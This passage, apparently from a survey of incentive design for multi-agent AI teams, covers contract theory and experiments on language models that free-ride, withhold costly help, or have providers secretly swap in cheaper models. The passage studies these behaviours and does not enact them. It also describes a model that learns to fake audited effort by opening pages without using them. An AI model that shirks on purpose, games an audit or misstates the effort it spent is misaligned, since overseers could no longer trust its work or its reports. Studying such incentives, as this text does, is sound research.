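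The bonus needed to motivate effort also rises with the distance between tasks. If effort costs c and two tasks are a distance d apart, their answers match with probability (1 + e^(−λd))/2, where λ is the rate at which the answer can change along the line. Under the simple matching rule, the bonus must be at least 2c × e^(λd), which is twice the cost of effort for identical tasks and 5.4 times the cost when λd is 1. The principal therefore has a reason to cluster tasks around what it already knows and neglect unfamiliar ones. Assigning tasks randomly and confidentially eases this conflict between motivating workers and covering unfamiliar tasks. The principal occasionally gives two workers closely related tasks and offers a large bonus, and workers always have a reason to work because they don't know when this is happening.

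The model is about human organisations, but an orchestrator could copy the chain by giving neighbouring sub-agents one country in common and looking up one of the first agent's countries itself. The method would work less well if the sub-agents were copies of one language model, because two copies that guess from memory may give the same wrong figure. A match between them is therefore weaker evidence of effort than in the theoretical model, where a shirker's report is pure noise.

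### Breaking the budget

In the earlier example, paying each of the five agents 60 points if output reaches 500, and nothing otherwise, makes full effort an equilibrium. Holmström argued that a team may need an outsider to run such a scheme. The outsider keeps the other 200 points if the team reaches the target and the whole output if it falls short. The outsider doesn't have to monitor anyone or find out who caused a shortfall.

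Eswaran and Kotwal pointed out in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (1984) that the scheme gives the outsider a reason to want the team to fail. If one agent supplies nothing, output is 400 and the outsider keeps all of it. The outsider could secretly pay that agent 50 points to be idle and still have 350, compared with 200 when everyone works. The agent would have 50 points instead of the 10 it has left after subtracting the cost of its effort. Bad luck is another problem, since a single accident would leave every agent unpaid.

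A developer who trains a team on a pass-or-fail reward has no such interest in failure. But Holmström's scheme also relies on a target with no slack, and a grader that accepts four sound parts out of five lets the team pass with one faulty part.

### Paying a team on a joint outcome

Real tasks involve luck, and bonuses can cost the principal money. *Free-Riding and Free-Labor in Combinatorial Agency*, by Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, extends their earlier work on combinatorial agency, a model that includes both. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) credits that earlier work with pioneering the study of contracts as a computational problem. In this model, each agent has a sub-task that is more likely to succeed if it makes an effort, and a fixed rule determines which combinations of successful sub-tasks make the project succeed. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded.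 It can promise each agent a bonus for success but can't fine anyone. The smallest bonus that makes an agent work is the agent's cost of effort divided by how much that effort raises the project's chance of success.

A principal can gain by turning down free labour. Suppose two agents each work on one sub-task of a project, which succeeds if either sub-task does. Effort costs an agent 1 and raises its chance of succeeding at its sub-task from 20% to 80%. Success is worth 4 to the principal, who pays only agent A to make an effort. Agent B makes no effort but still succeeds at its sub-task 20% of the time, at no cost to the principal.

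| | B stays | Principal removes B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if A works | 84% | 80% |
| Chance of success if A shirks | 36% | 20% |
| Bonus A needs | 2.08 | 1.67 |
| Principal's expected gain | 1.61 | 1.87 |

B's lucky guesses make success depend less on A's effort, so A needs a larger bonus to work, and here the extra bonus costs more than the guesses are worth. Babaioff and colleagues state that the principal should pay one agent and remove the other when the project's value is between 3.04 and 118.75, but their own payment formula gives an upper limit of only about 10.4. Above that, the extra four percentage points in the chance of success are worth more than the saving on the bonus.

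A developer who spends nothing on reward points wouldn't mind offering a larger bonus. But if the bonus is fixed, adding an agent can still do harm, even if its labour is free. With a bonus of 1.8, agent A works if B is absent and shirks if B is present, so removing B raises the chance of success from 36% to 80%.

Babaioff and colleagues prove that the only kind of project for which free labour is always worth using is one that needs every sub-task to succeed. Under any other rule, some combination of success probabilities makes it worth removing an agent. The arrangement of a team matters for the same reason. Suppose a team has two searchers and two checkers, and the project needs one successful search and one successful check. Pooling them lets any search combine with any check, which is more reliable than two separate pairs. But backups within the pool make each agent's effort less decisive,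 so with the same success probabilities as before and a project worth 110, the best contract for the pool gives the principal about 74, compared with 75.6 for separate pairs.

### When agents can see each other's effort

Eyal Winter showed in *Transparency and Incentives among Peers* (2010) that whether it helps to let agents watch one another depends on how their efforts combine. Suppose agent A goes first and agent B sees whether A made an effort. Effort costs 0.1. The project succeeds 90% of the time if both work, 40% if one does and 20% if neither does, so each agent's effort adds more when the other works too.

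If B could not see A's effort, each agent would need a bonus of 0.2 to work, because shirking while the other worked would lower the project's chance of success by 50 percentage points. When B can see A's effort, the same bonus gets B to work if A has worked, but not if A has shirked, because B's effort would then add only 20 points. Shirking by A therefore lowers the chance of success from 90% to 20%, so a bonus of about 0.14 is enough to get A to work.

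Now suppose the project succeeds 70% of the time with one worker, with the other figures unchanged. Each agent's effort then adds less to the chance of success when the other works than when the other shirks, and each needs a bonus of 0.5. B will work even after seeing A shirk, because its effort raises the chance of success from 20% to 70%. Since A's shirking would not lead B to shirk, letting B see A's effort does not reduce the bonuses the principal has to pay.

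Winter's earlier paper, *Optimal Incentives for Sequential Production Processes* (2006), found that agents later in a production line need larger bonuses even when all the jobs are equally important. Early agents need smaller bonuses because their shirking can make the agents after them give up, a deterrent the last agent doesn't face.

Seeing past effort has a different effect in a threshold team. Consider a team of five agents who act in turn and see what earlier agents did, where three must work for the team to succeed. The first two can shirk because they know the last three will each be pivotal. The team then always succeeds, provided that work never fails. When agents couldn't see each other's effort and each worked 76% of the time, as in the earlier example, they succeeded in only 91% of attempts. But since only the last three agents work, the team fails if any of their tools breaks.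 The agents must also see actual effort. If they see only messages, an idle agent can claim to have done its part, and a later agent that believes it may shirk too.

### Hidden models and hidden tokens

An AI provider can economise on more than the amount of work, because the user may not know which model did it. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model an agent that secretly chooses both a language model and a number of tokens. The user sees the quality of the output and pays the agent a share α of its value. Quality rises with the number of tokens x and then levels off:

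quality = M × (1 − e^(−kx))

M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and k measures how quickly it gets there. If a token costs the agent c and the agent's share is α, it does best to spend (1/k) × ln(α/τ) tokens, where τ = c/(Mk). At a share of τ or less, it spends none. Raising the share increases token use gradually, but the agent can switch models abruptly, at the threshold where the better model's extra quality starts to outweigh its extra cost. For a given model, the user's best share is √τ, provided the agent would choose that model at that share. If the agent would choose the cheaper model, the user has to raise the share to the switching threshold to get the better one.

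Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to small open-weight models. When tokens from the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 cost four times as much as those from the 1-billion version, the threshold share on a set of mathematics problems was 0.367. According to the fitted curves, accuracy is about 47% just below the threshold and about 70% just above it, so a user who trimmed the share slightly to save money could lose a third of the correct answers. If five such agents had to split the value of their combined output equally, each would receive 0.2 of what its own work added, which is below the threshold, and would choose the smaller model.

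Trial-and-error learning algorithms in the agent's role found thresholds typically within 10–15% of the predicted ones. This shows that an agent pursuing the stated payoff can find the predicted choice, but it doesn't show that providers behave this way. Sreenivas and Larson chose most of the token prices so that a switch would occur, and they assumed that checking quality costs nothing.

Saig and colleagues drop the assumption that checking is free. In one of their tests, the user first looks at the length of an answer and can then pay to have it compared with a reference answer from GPT-4. Length was a useful clue because GPT-4o mini tended to write longer answers than the more expensive GPT-4o. Under the best contract, the user pays $0.03 for a long answer without further checking. The user has short answers compared with the reference and pays $0.47 for each one that wins. If a winning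 answer is worth $2, this contract leaves the user 14% better off than the best contract without a selective second check.

### Can a penalty matter to a model?

One objection to all of these theoretical models is that a language model has no use for points or money. The strength of this objection depends on where the penalty applies.

A penalty stated in a prompt matters only if the model treats it as part of its task, and it may not. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) compared describing incentives in a prompt with changing the resources an agent received, using two language models and 60 tasks in 240 runs. Describing incentives had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Changing the resources raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Additional computing could explain that improvement, so it isn't evidence that the agents responded to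 a reward. The study could also have missed a small effect of describing incentives, and motivational wording is a weaker test than a game with exact payoffs. When Sreenivas and Larson prompted a much stronger language model to choose for the agent, the models it chose broadly matched the theory, but the token budgets it set did not. Experiments with explicit sanctions test more directly whether stated penalties change behavior.

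A penalty applied in training can work whether or not the model cares about it. If the developer audits training runs and subtracts points for shirking, training makes shirking less likely, provided that shirking scores worse on average than working. The audit condition then describes average scores, where c is whatever the training reward subtracts for effort. In training, however, the trade-off between q and P also depends on variance. Auditing 1% of runs with a penalty of 5.14 gives the same average penalty as auditing 10.3% with a penalty of 0.5, but the variance is about eleven times as large, which makes learning slower and less reliable. Training also rewards whatever passes the audit. If the auditor counts page visits, a model may learn to open pages without using them.

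A provider that pays for computing has a financial reason to respond to a penalty. The objection therefore has little force against the contracts that Saig and colleagues study, where a company decides whether to substitute a cheaper model. Such a contract can make the company run a better model or allow more tokens, but it changes a sub-agent's habits only if the company then changes the sub-agent's prompts, training or surrounding system. If one company runs both the orchestrator and the sub-agents, a fine from one to the other only moves money within the company. It does not affect the work unless the company uses it to change something that shapes the agents' behaviour.

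## Experiment: paying a private cost to help another agent

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* presents one of the most direct tests of whether a language model stops helping its team at the point where theory predicts a selfish agent would. Dane Malenfant of McGill University designed the test and named it the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. In the game, an agent gives up its own reward to look up a fact for a colleague.

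Malenfant ran the game on eighteen models. Five got the fullest testing, all through online interfaces: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra. The other thirteen are smaller models whose weights anyone can download.

### One episode

The standard game has two agents, and each owns a case with several options. Every option has a public utility score, and one option is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can look up which one it is, and it bears a private cost for doing so.

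In Malenfant's worked example, agent 1 can choose between A (utility 13), C (8), B (6) and D (2), and A is unsafe. Agent 2 can choose between C (11), A (10), D (7) and B (5), and C is unsafe. The episode then runs as follows:

1. Each agent either answers an easy question about its own case, such as which option has the lowest utility, or queries the other agent's case. A correct answer earns 0.35 points. A query costs 0.10 points and uses up the chance to answer. If agent 1 queries, it learns that C is unsafe in agent 2's case.
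2. An agent that queried can post an anonymous warning on a public board, naming the case and the unsafe option.
3. Each agent picks an option for its own case. The right choice is the safe option with the highest utility, which is C for agent 1 and A for agent 2. It earns 0.15 points, and every agent gets another 0.50 if the whole team chooses correctly.

In the standard game, the highest-utility option is always the unsafe one. The rules don't mention this, so an agent without a warning tends to pick the option that makes the team fail. A team that spotted the pattern could succeed without querying, and some models learned to do so when Malenfant optimised their prompts.

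### Why an agent should be 90% sure of its partner

If both agents query, post accurate warnings and heed them, each gets 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55 points. If both answer their own questions, each gets 0.35, because neither has a warning and both make the wrong final choice. If only one queries, it loses 0.10 and earns nothing, while its partner gets 0.35 for answering its own question and 0.15 for a correct final choice.

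| Points for the agent | Partner queries | Partner doesn't query |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent doesn't query | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If the agent thinks its partner will query with probability p, its expected payoff is 0.55p − 0.10(1 − p) from querying and 0.50p + 0.35(1 − p) from not querying. The two are equal at p = 0.90, so a selfish agent should query only if it is more than 90% sure its partner will query. The threshold rule gives the same number. Querying reduces the agent's payoff by 0.45 in total, including the forgone 0.35, and success adds 0.50, so the query's chance of being pivotal has to be at least 0.45/0.50.

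The game is a stag hunt with two equilibria, one where both agents query and one where neither does. An agent loses 0.45 points if it queries alone, but only 0.05 if it fails to query when its partner does.

When the query cost rises above 0.15, mutual querying is no longer self-enforcing, because an agent whose partner is certain to query does better by not querying. At a cost of 0.20, for example, that agent gets 0.50 by not querying and 0.45 by querying. The pair still does better if both agents query (0.45 each) than if neither does (0.35 each), and this remains true until the cost reaches 0.30.

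When the cost of a query is between 0.15 and 0.30, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. This range is the most informative because a selfish agent should stop querying at 0.15, while a pair that maximises its joint score should continue to 0.30. Malenfant checked the software with two simple scripts, one that followed its private payoff and one that maximised the joint score. At a cost of 0.20, the first never queried and the second always did.

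### What the models did at the standard cost

When a query cost 0.10, GPT-5.6 Sol queried in every decision and all its teams succeeded. Opus 4.8 queried in 90.0% of decisions, and 77.8% of its teams succeeded. Muse queried in 51.1% of decisions, and 22.2% of its teams succeeded. Nemotron queried in 44.4%, and 20.0% of its teams succeeded. Fable queried in 26.7%, and none of its teams succeeded.

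Some small models queried often and still failed. Gemma-2-2B queried in 77.8% of decisions and OLMo-7B in 76.9%, more often than three of the five large models. But the information led to a correct final choice in only 9.2% and 11.2% of cases, respectively, and almost none of their teams succeeded. The failures came after the query, in the warning or the final choice.

Broken formatting also lowered some query rates, because the software records an unreadable reply as a decision not to query. Mistral NeMo 12B produced valid output throughout only 7.4% of episodes, so we can infer very little about its willingness to help from its 6.8% query rate. Two small reasoning models, OpenThinker3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, had a similar problem. Malenfant gave them a much larger token limit, which sharply raised their share of valid output, but still none of their teams succeeded. Gemma 4B is the clearest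 example of a model that didn't help, since its output was always valid and it queried only 2.3% of the time.

The averages for these thirteen models aren't directly comparable to the figures for the five large models, because the averages cover fifteen combinations of costs, rewards, group sizes and note types, while the large models' figures come from the standard settings alone.

### Raising the cost of helping

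Malenfant then varied the query cost from 0 to 0.40 and kept the rest of the game the same. Each figure below is the percentage of decisions in which the model queried, measured over 45 two-agent episodes.

| Query cost | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 77.8 | 70.0 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 53.3 | 45.6 | 13.3 |
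| Muse Spark 1.1 | 76.7 | 47.8 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.6 | 26.7 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 48.9 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 20.0 | 24.4 |

All five queried less as the cost rose, but only Sol and Opus switched cleanly from helping to answering their own questions. Both produced valid output at every cost. Sol's query rate fell by about 21 points as the cost passed 0.15, where mutual querying stops being self-enforcing, and by another 66 points between 0.30 and 0.40, where querying no longer benefits even the pair as a whole. Opus's largest drop, of 33 points, came just after 0.15, but it still queried about half the time between 0.20 and 0.30, where a selfish player would never query.

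Muse's score declined mostly because less of its output was valid. The share of valid output fell from 72.2% when querying was free to 3.3% at a cost of 0.40. Muse also didn't earn the 0.35-point reward for its own question at any cost level, which a model maximizing its own reward would at least have done. One possible cause is the limit of 4,098 tokens per reply, since a model that reasons for too long may be cut off before it states an action.

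Fable switched to its own question, but at a much lower cost than the payoffs warrant. At a cost of 0.15, it queried only 5.6% of the time and collected its own reward 93.3% of the time. Its teams failed at every cost, including zero, and only about half of its output was valid throughout an episode. Nemotron responded weakly to the cost. Its query rate roughly halved, but it didn't earn the reward for its own question more often, and its output became less reliable.

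As a second check, the experiment varied the reward for team success, with the query cost back at 0.10. Mutual querying is jointly worthwhile when each agent's reward is above 0.30, but self-enforcing only when it is 0.45 or above. At 0.40, where a selfish agent would still refuse, Sol queried in 90.0% of decisions and Opus in 88.9%. Neither queried when there was no reward. Fable needed a larger reward, querying in 20.0% of decisions at 0.50 and 67.8% at 0.80, though its teams still never succeeded. Nemotron's rate rose from 17.8% with no team reward to 56.7% with a reward of 1 point. Muse's rate also rose, but unevenly.

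### Cooperation or obedience

Sol and Opus often helped when helping raised the pair's combined payoff but lowered the helper's own. This could be cooperation or obedience. The software's overall score for an episode is the average of the agents' payoffs, so a model that took this score as its goal would help in these cases even if it had no concern for its partner.

The available prompt wording doesn't settle the matter. The generic instruction for the first move appears to be to choose an action for one agent and follow the task rules. It includes no goal, though the rules themselves may. When the small model Command R7B rewrote its own instructions during prompt optimisation, it described the objective as making safe, high-utility choices and helping the group avoid unsafe ones. This is weak evidence about the original rules, because models sometimes add things when they rewrite instructions.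 Gemma-2-2B, for example, added an adversary that doesn't exist in the game.

Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which the prompt set the agent's private payoff as its objective. A scripted partner always did its part, so the team succeeded if the tested agent queried and failed if it didn't. Malenfant varied the query cost, k, and the agent's private share of the team's reward, α. The two agents' team rewards added up to 1 point, so the agent's payoffs were:

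query: 0.15 + α − k

don't query: 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50

A selfish agent should therefore query if α is greater than 0.35 + k. If the cost k is 0.10, for instance, the agent needs more than 45% of the team's reward. Below that threshold, querying still helps the team but leaves the agent worse off.

Each of the five models made 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of cost and share. Each also answered 1,005 questions about which action had the higher payoff and got at least 99.7% of them right, so misunderstanding the payoffs can't explain much of the behavior described below.

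Sol, Opus and Nemotron switched close to the predicted boundary. The share at which each began to query more than half the time differed from the prediction by an average of 0.013 for Sol, 0.030 for Opus and 0.024 for Nemotron. These small differences are not a reliable ranking of precision. Around the boundary, the private gain from querying moved in steps of 0.05 points, and Malenfant estimated the switching point by drawing a line between neighbouring steps, so much of the error depends on what a model does at an exact tie. Sol queried in 68.9% of ties, which made its estimated switch slightly early, and Nemotron queried in 2.7%, which made its estimated switch slightly late.

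Muse and Fable queried more than half the time at every combination, so they have no switching point to estimate.

The two experiments can be compared directly. In the ordinary game with a query cost of 0.20, an agent loses 0.05 points by querying even if its partner is certain to query too. The second experiment includes 405 decisions per model, spread over nine costs, in which querying also loses exactly 0.05. The query rates are:

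| | Private payoff as the objective, scripted partner | Ordinary game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 53.3% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0% | 31.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.8% | 1.1% |

Neither selfishness nor a steady concern for its partner can explain both of Sol's numbers. Sol helped in the ordinary game, even though its private sacrifice there was at least as large and its partner might not query. The simplest explanation is that Sol pursued the objective it understood the prompt to set. If so, it was being obedient both when it cooperated in the ordinary game and when it refused to help in the second experiment. This is an inference from the pattern, because the prompts also differed in other ways and the experiment did not isolate the effect of the objective.

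### Helping at a loss

Some models helped even when the prompt told them to look after their own payoff. Across the 1,395 decisions in which querying lowered the model's own payoff, Fable queried 97.9% of the time, Muse 70.2% and Opus 46.3%. Sol and Nemotron never queried.

The models also gave a one-line reason for each choice. Fable typically wrote that it would earn slightly more by not querying, but rejected the gain. In one answer it wrote, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." Muse sometimes cited a duty to public safety and sometimes chose the option with the higher payoff. The stated reasons don't prove what produced the choices, but together with the near-perfect scores on the payoff questions, they make an arithmetic mistake an unlikely explanation.

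The prompt may have encouraged this, because it required a line with a payoff check and a "safety-or-format check", which could lead a model to think about safety when it otherwise wouldn't have. The harm was also certain, since the scripted partner would choose the unsafe option if there was no query. In the ordinary game a query might be wasted, and Fable hardly helped once a query cost 0.15 or more. Fable's willingness to help may depend on whether it is sure that the help will work.

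Opus's pattern is stranger, because it queried more often when querying lost it more points. It queried 14.8% of the time when the loss was only 0.05 points, and about 59% of the time when the loss was larger. An agent that weighed its own loss against a fixed concern for its partner would query less often as the loss grew. Perhaps a larger loss makes the choice look more like a moral conflict and less like a calculation, but nobody has tested that.

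Language models have shown similar inconsistency in other games. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed them in social dilemmas where an ethical norm conflicted with the payoff. How they acted varied substantially with the model, the moral framing and the opponent's behaviour, and no model always acted morally.

### Larger groups

Malenfant also enlarged the group from two agents to ten for every large model except Fable. The agents form a ring, and each can look up the hazard only in the next agent's case. Every agent has to choose correctly for the team to succeed, so a single missing query makes the team fail unless the agent who needed it guesses correctly.

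A selfish agent should query only if the chance that all the others query is at least 90%. In a group of ten, that means being at least 98.8% sure that each of the nine others will query, if they decide independently. The table shows the required confidence and the percentage of decisions in which each model queried, with the query cost at 0.10.

| Group size | Confidence needed in each colleague | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Nemotron | Muse |
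|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.900 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 47.8 |
| 3 | 0.949 | 74.1 | 100.0 | 45.9 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 0.974 | 38.2 | 97.3 | 41.3 | 27.1 |
| 10 | 0.988 | 14.7 | 96.0 | 43.8 | 17.6 |

Team success fell for all four models, for different reasons. Sol kept querying, but when each of ten agents gets its part right 96% of the time, all ten get theirs right only about 66% of the time, close to the observed 68.9%. Nemotron's query rate stayed between 36% and 50%, far too low for a task that needs every agent. Muse queried less, but its valid output also fell from 44.4% to 12.7%, so its results don't show whether it was unwilling to query or failed to follow the format.

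Opus is the only model that clearly withdrew effort. Its output was valid in every episode, and the agents that didn't query collected the reward for their own question at every group size. No Opus team of six or more agents succeeded.

#### Free-riding or doubt

Opus's decline meets the conditions for shirking. Opus could do the work, it did less in larger groups, and its query rate responded to payoffs in the other tests. But the decline doesn't fit the usual explanation of free-riding, in which each agent expects a colleague to step in, because only one agent can look up each hazard. An agent that doesn't query can still benefit from a warning about its own case, worth 0.15 points, but it would receive that warning whether or not it queried, so adding agents doesn't make not querying more rewarding.

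A larger team gives an agent more colleagues to doubt, so even an agent that cared only about the group's total score would have a reason to stop querying. If the team is going to fail anyway, an agent that queries loses 0.45 points and a colleague gains 0.15, a net loss of 0.30 for the group. If everyone else queries, the same query also secures 0.50 points for every member. A fully cooperative agent in a team of two should therefore query if it is at least 30% sure that its partner will. In a team of ten, it should be about 73% sure of each colleague. These thresholds are lower than a selfish agent's, but they also rise with team size.

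The private-payoff experiment provides some evidence that doubt about the partner reduces querying. Opus queried in all 405 decisions when its partner was certain to cooperate and its private gain from querying was 0.05 points, the same as in the standard two-agent game. In the standard game, where it had to guess what its partner would do, it queried 90.0% of the time.

But doubt can't be the whole explanation if Opus was calculating carefully. A selfish agent that knew how often its colleagues queried would have stopped querying at three agents, because their rate of 74.1% was far below the required 94.9%. Opus's query rate fell gradually, and was slightly higher in groups of six (46.3%) than in groups of five. A longer prompt describing more agents could also have affected its choice, as could habits picked up from human writing about large groups.

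Running the ten-agent game with nine scripted colleagues would help to separate these explanations. If Opus queried again once the prompt guaranteed that the others would, the cause was probably doubt about whether they would query. If it still didn't, something else would have to be the cause.

Sol's behaviour in the same setting fits a model that pursues the joint score. Each of its nine colleagues queries 96% of the time, so the chance that all nine do so is about 69%. A selfish agent would need a 90% chance to justify querying, but an agent that maximises the group's total would need only 6%.

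### How steady the numbers are

The evidence comes from one single-author preprint. The costs are only points in a prompt, so the results show how models respond to a described incentive but not whether they withhold effort when the prompt doesn't describe one.

Each figure in the cost and group-size tests comes from only 45 episodes, so the figures can be noisy. Malenfant measured Nemotron four times at the standard settings and got query rates of 44.4%, 38.9%, 36.7% and 27.8%. That 17-point spread is more than half as large as Nemotron's whole decline in the cost test, so the shape of its curve deserves little weight. The swings of 75 points or more in Opus and Sol are far too large to be explained by noise of this size.

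A more serious puzzle is how much the baseline rates depend on the prompt. In separate control runs, Malenfant changed which option was unsafe, so the unsafe option no longer always had the highest utility. An agent can't see this change before it decides whether to query, so the change shouldn't affect the decision. Yet unoptimised Opus's query rate fell from 90.0% in the standard game to 0.0% and 0.3% in the two altered versions, while Muse's rose from 51.1% to about 86%.

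The runs probably differed in something besides the hidden hazard, most likely the wording or packaging of the prompt. If so, Opus's 90% reflects its behavior under one particular prompt and may not carry over to another. Changes within a single test are more trustworthy because only the cost, the reward or the number of agents was meant to vary.

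## Experiments: contribution games that need enough agents to join

In the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, every agent had to choose correctly, so a larger group also needed more agents to help. Contribution games from economics can vary group size separately from the number of agents that must help. Players contribute by naming an amount or picking one of two options, and the result depends on how many others contribute.

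Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, ran six such games on 41 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the standard set-up, ten copies of one model play in two groups of five, and each player's prompt gives the rules and payoffs. Three of the games have a minimum that the players must reach together.

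### Three games with a minimum to reach

In the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and receives twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus its own effort. If all ten players choose 10, each gets 10 points. If one chooses 0 instead, the other nine each get −10. A player does best by matching the lowest effort it expects from the others, so any level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. The game is a stag hunt with eleven levels of effort instead of two. In human groups, average effort usually falls to 3 or 4 within ten rounds.

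The collective-risk game lasts ten rounds. Each player gets 10 tokens a round and decides how many to put towards a shared target of 100. If the group reaches the target, everyone keeps what they saved. If it doesn't, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses everything. An equal share is 1 token per player per round, which leaves each player with 90. (Kumar and colleagues give the equal share as 1.25, which would be right for eight players.)

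If the other nine players contribute 90 tokens in total, a player that withholds its 10 keeps 100 tokens but has an even chance of losing them, which leaves it with 50 on average. Contributing its 10 leaves it with 90, so equal sharing is an equilibrium. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, because a player could then reach the target alone only by giving up all its tokens.

The O-ring game takes its name from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each player withdraws between 0 and 10 units from a shared pool of 200 and pays 1 point per unit. The units set the quality of its work, q, which is the number withdrawn divided by 10. A team's output is

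1000 × (share of the pool left) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅

If both teams produce at least 50, every player gets 20 points. When everyone withdraws 6 units, each team produces about 54 and each player ends up with 14 points. If one player then withdraws only 5, its team produces about 46 and all ten players lose the reward.

### What the models contributed

Kumar and colleagues describe two contrasting groups of models and give three examples of each. The table also includes a common-pool game, in which ten players each take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100, and whatever remains is tripled and split equally among them.

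| | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-1B | OLMo-3.1-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, Phi-4 | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link effort | 9.9–10.0 | 6.1–9.5 | 10 |
| Collective-risk tokens per round | 8.7–9.8 | 1.0–2.1 | 1 |
| Tokens taken from the common pool | 9.5–10.0 | 4.1–5.3 | 0 |

The small models look generous in the first two games and greedy in the third. A tendency to pick high numbers, whatever the numbers stand for, would explain all three results. In the collective-risk game, ten players giving about 9 tokens each pass the target in the second round. The prompt shows the running total, but these models kept giving and finished with between 2 and 13 tokens each instead of 90.

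The larger models contributed roughly an equal share on average, which shows no general free-riding. The average would be the same, though, if one player gave nothing and another gave double.

Across all the models, play came close to the group's best outcome 64% of the time in the weakest-link game, but only 2.4% of the time in a public goods game where a selfish player should contribute nothing. The pivotality rule predicts this order, since any one player can ruin the weakest-link result. But the weakest-link prompt states that everyone does best when all players choose 10, and a model that always picks high numbers would do well there too.

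Kumar and colleagues pooled results across games with groups of 3 to 10 agents and found that group size made no clear difference to how close play came to the best outcome. Larger models came closer to it. Reasoning variants did no better or worse on average, whereas in earlier experiments by Piedrahita and colleagues, reasoning models free-rode more.

### Whether the games predict teamwork

The same models then did actual work in four teams of two or three agents, taking turns to analyse a dataset, build a model, evaluate it and write a report. They shared one computing budget. In the ecology task, for example, the report should mention a sudden shift in the animal populations. GPT-5.4 mini graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

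Kumar and colleagues related these grades to behaviour in all six games across 3,473 combinations of model and condition. They controlled for the task, budget, team size, model size, whether the model was a reasoning variant, and its scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge and mathematics. The table shows how much a grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each behaviour.

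| | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Collective-risk contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-ring units withdrawn | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

All nine 95% intervals exclude zero. But the link between weakest-link effort and accuracy is modest, given an average accuracy of about 0.26. Models that chose more effort also wrote less complete reports, though the link with completeness became indistinguishable from zero when Kumar and colleagues estimated game behaviour separately from the grades. The full regression, including controls, explained 30% of the variation in accuracy, 53% in quality and 29% in completeness.

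The O-ring result is the most consistent. Its negative numbers mean that models which put more effort into the game wrote worse reports. Effort here means withdrawing units, which uses up a player's points but makes the team succeed. A player that shirks withdraws none. Taking too many units wastes points but doesn't make the teams fail, since even ten players who all take 10 produce 500 per team. Kumar and colleagues write that models which "withdraw from joint processes" do worse, as if withdrawing meant dropping out. Models that pick high numbers without working out what they need may also be poor at data analysis, in ways that the controls miss.

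The intervals are also probably too narrow. Each model has one average per game, so the 3,473 combinations contain only 41 separate values for each game behaviour. The regression estimates eleven effects from differences among those 41 models and has no term for any other differences among them. The games may be a cheap way to screen models, as Kumar and colleagues propose, but these results don't show that a model that free-rides in a game will also do so on work tasks.

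### Raising the threshold

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) varied group size and threshold in a repeated stag hunt with seven models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each group had two, three or five copies of one model, and the threshold ranged from one agent to the whole group. An agent that chooses stag gets 4 points if enough agents choose it and 0 otherwise, while an agent that chooses hare always gets 2. The agents choose in turn and can see earlier choices.

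Most of these games test corrupted communication. Software reverses the choices of certain agents before the others see them, and the reversed choices count towards the result. Only the two-agent groups also played without corruption. In the games without corruption, five of the seven models averaged exactly 4 points, which is possible only if every agent chose stag every time. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.64 and Llama 3.1 8B 3.56. Because almost every agent was already joining, a higher threshold could change little.

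The corrupted games don't settle the question either. In groups of five with a threshold of three, the agents' original choices would have met the threshold 97% of the time when the software reversed one agent, and 78% of the time when it reversed four. Actual success fell from 97% to 12%, mostly because of the reversals. Stricter thresholds could make the fall steeper, but that would be little evidence about willingness, since one reversal makes even a fully willing group fail if all five agents must choose stag. Liu and colleagues break down group success by threshold, but success gets harder as the threshold rises even if each agent is just as willing to join.

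In theory, a higher threshold should reduce engagement in this game. Stag is worth choosing if the agent thinks the group has at least an even chance of success with its help. In a group of five, the agent must therefore think each colleague is at least 16% likely to choose stag when the threshold is two, 39% when it is three and 84% when it is five.

The pivotality rule can predict the opposite, because an agent that expects most of its colleagues to work is more likely to be pivotal when the threshold is higher. The predictions differ because an idle agent in a threshold public good shares in the team's success, whereas an agent that chooses hare gets 2 points whatever the others do. No agent can therefore free-ride in the stag hunt, which tests whether agents will risk relying on one another. The prompt also gave the agents the goal of helping the group coordinate on the best equilibrium,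 which would encourage them to choose stag at any threshold.

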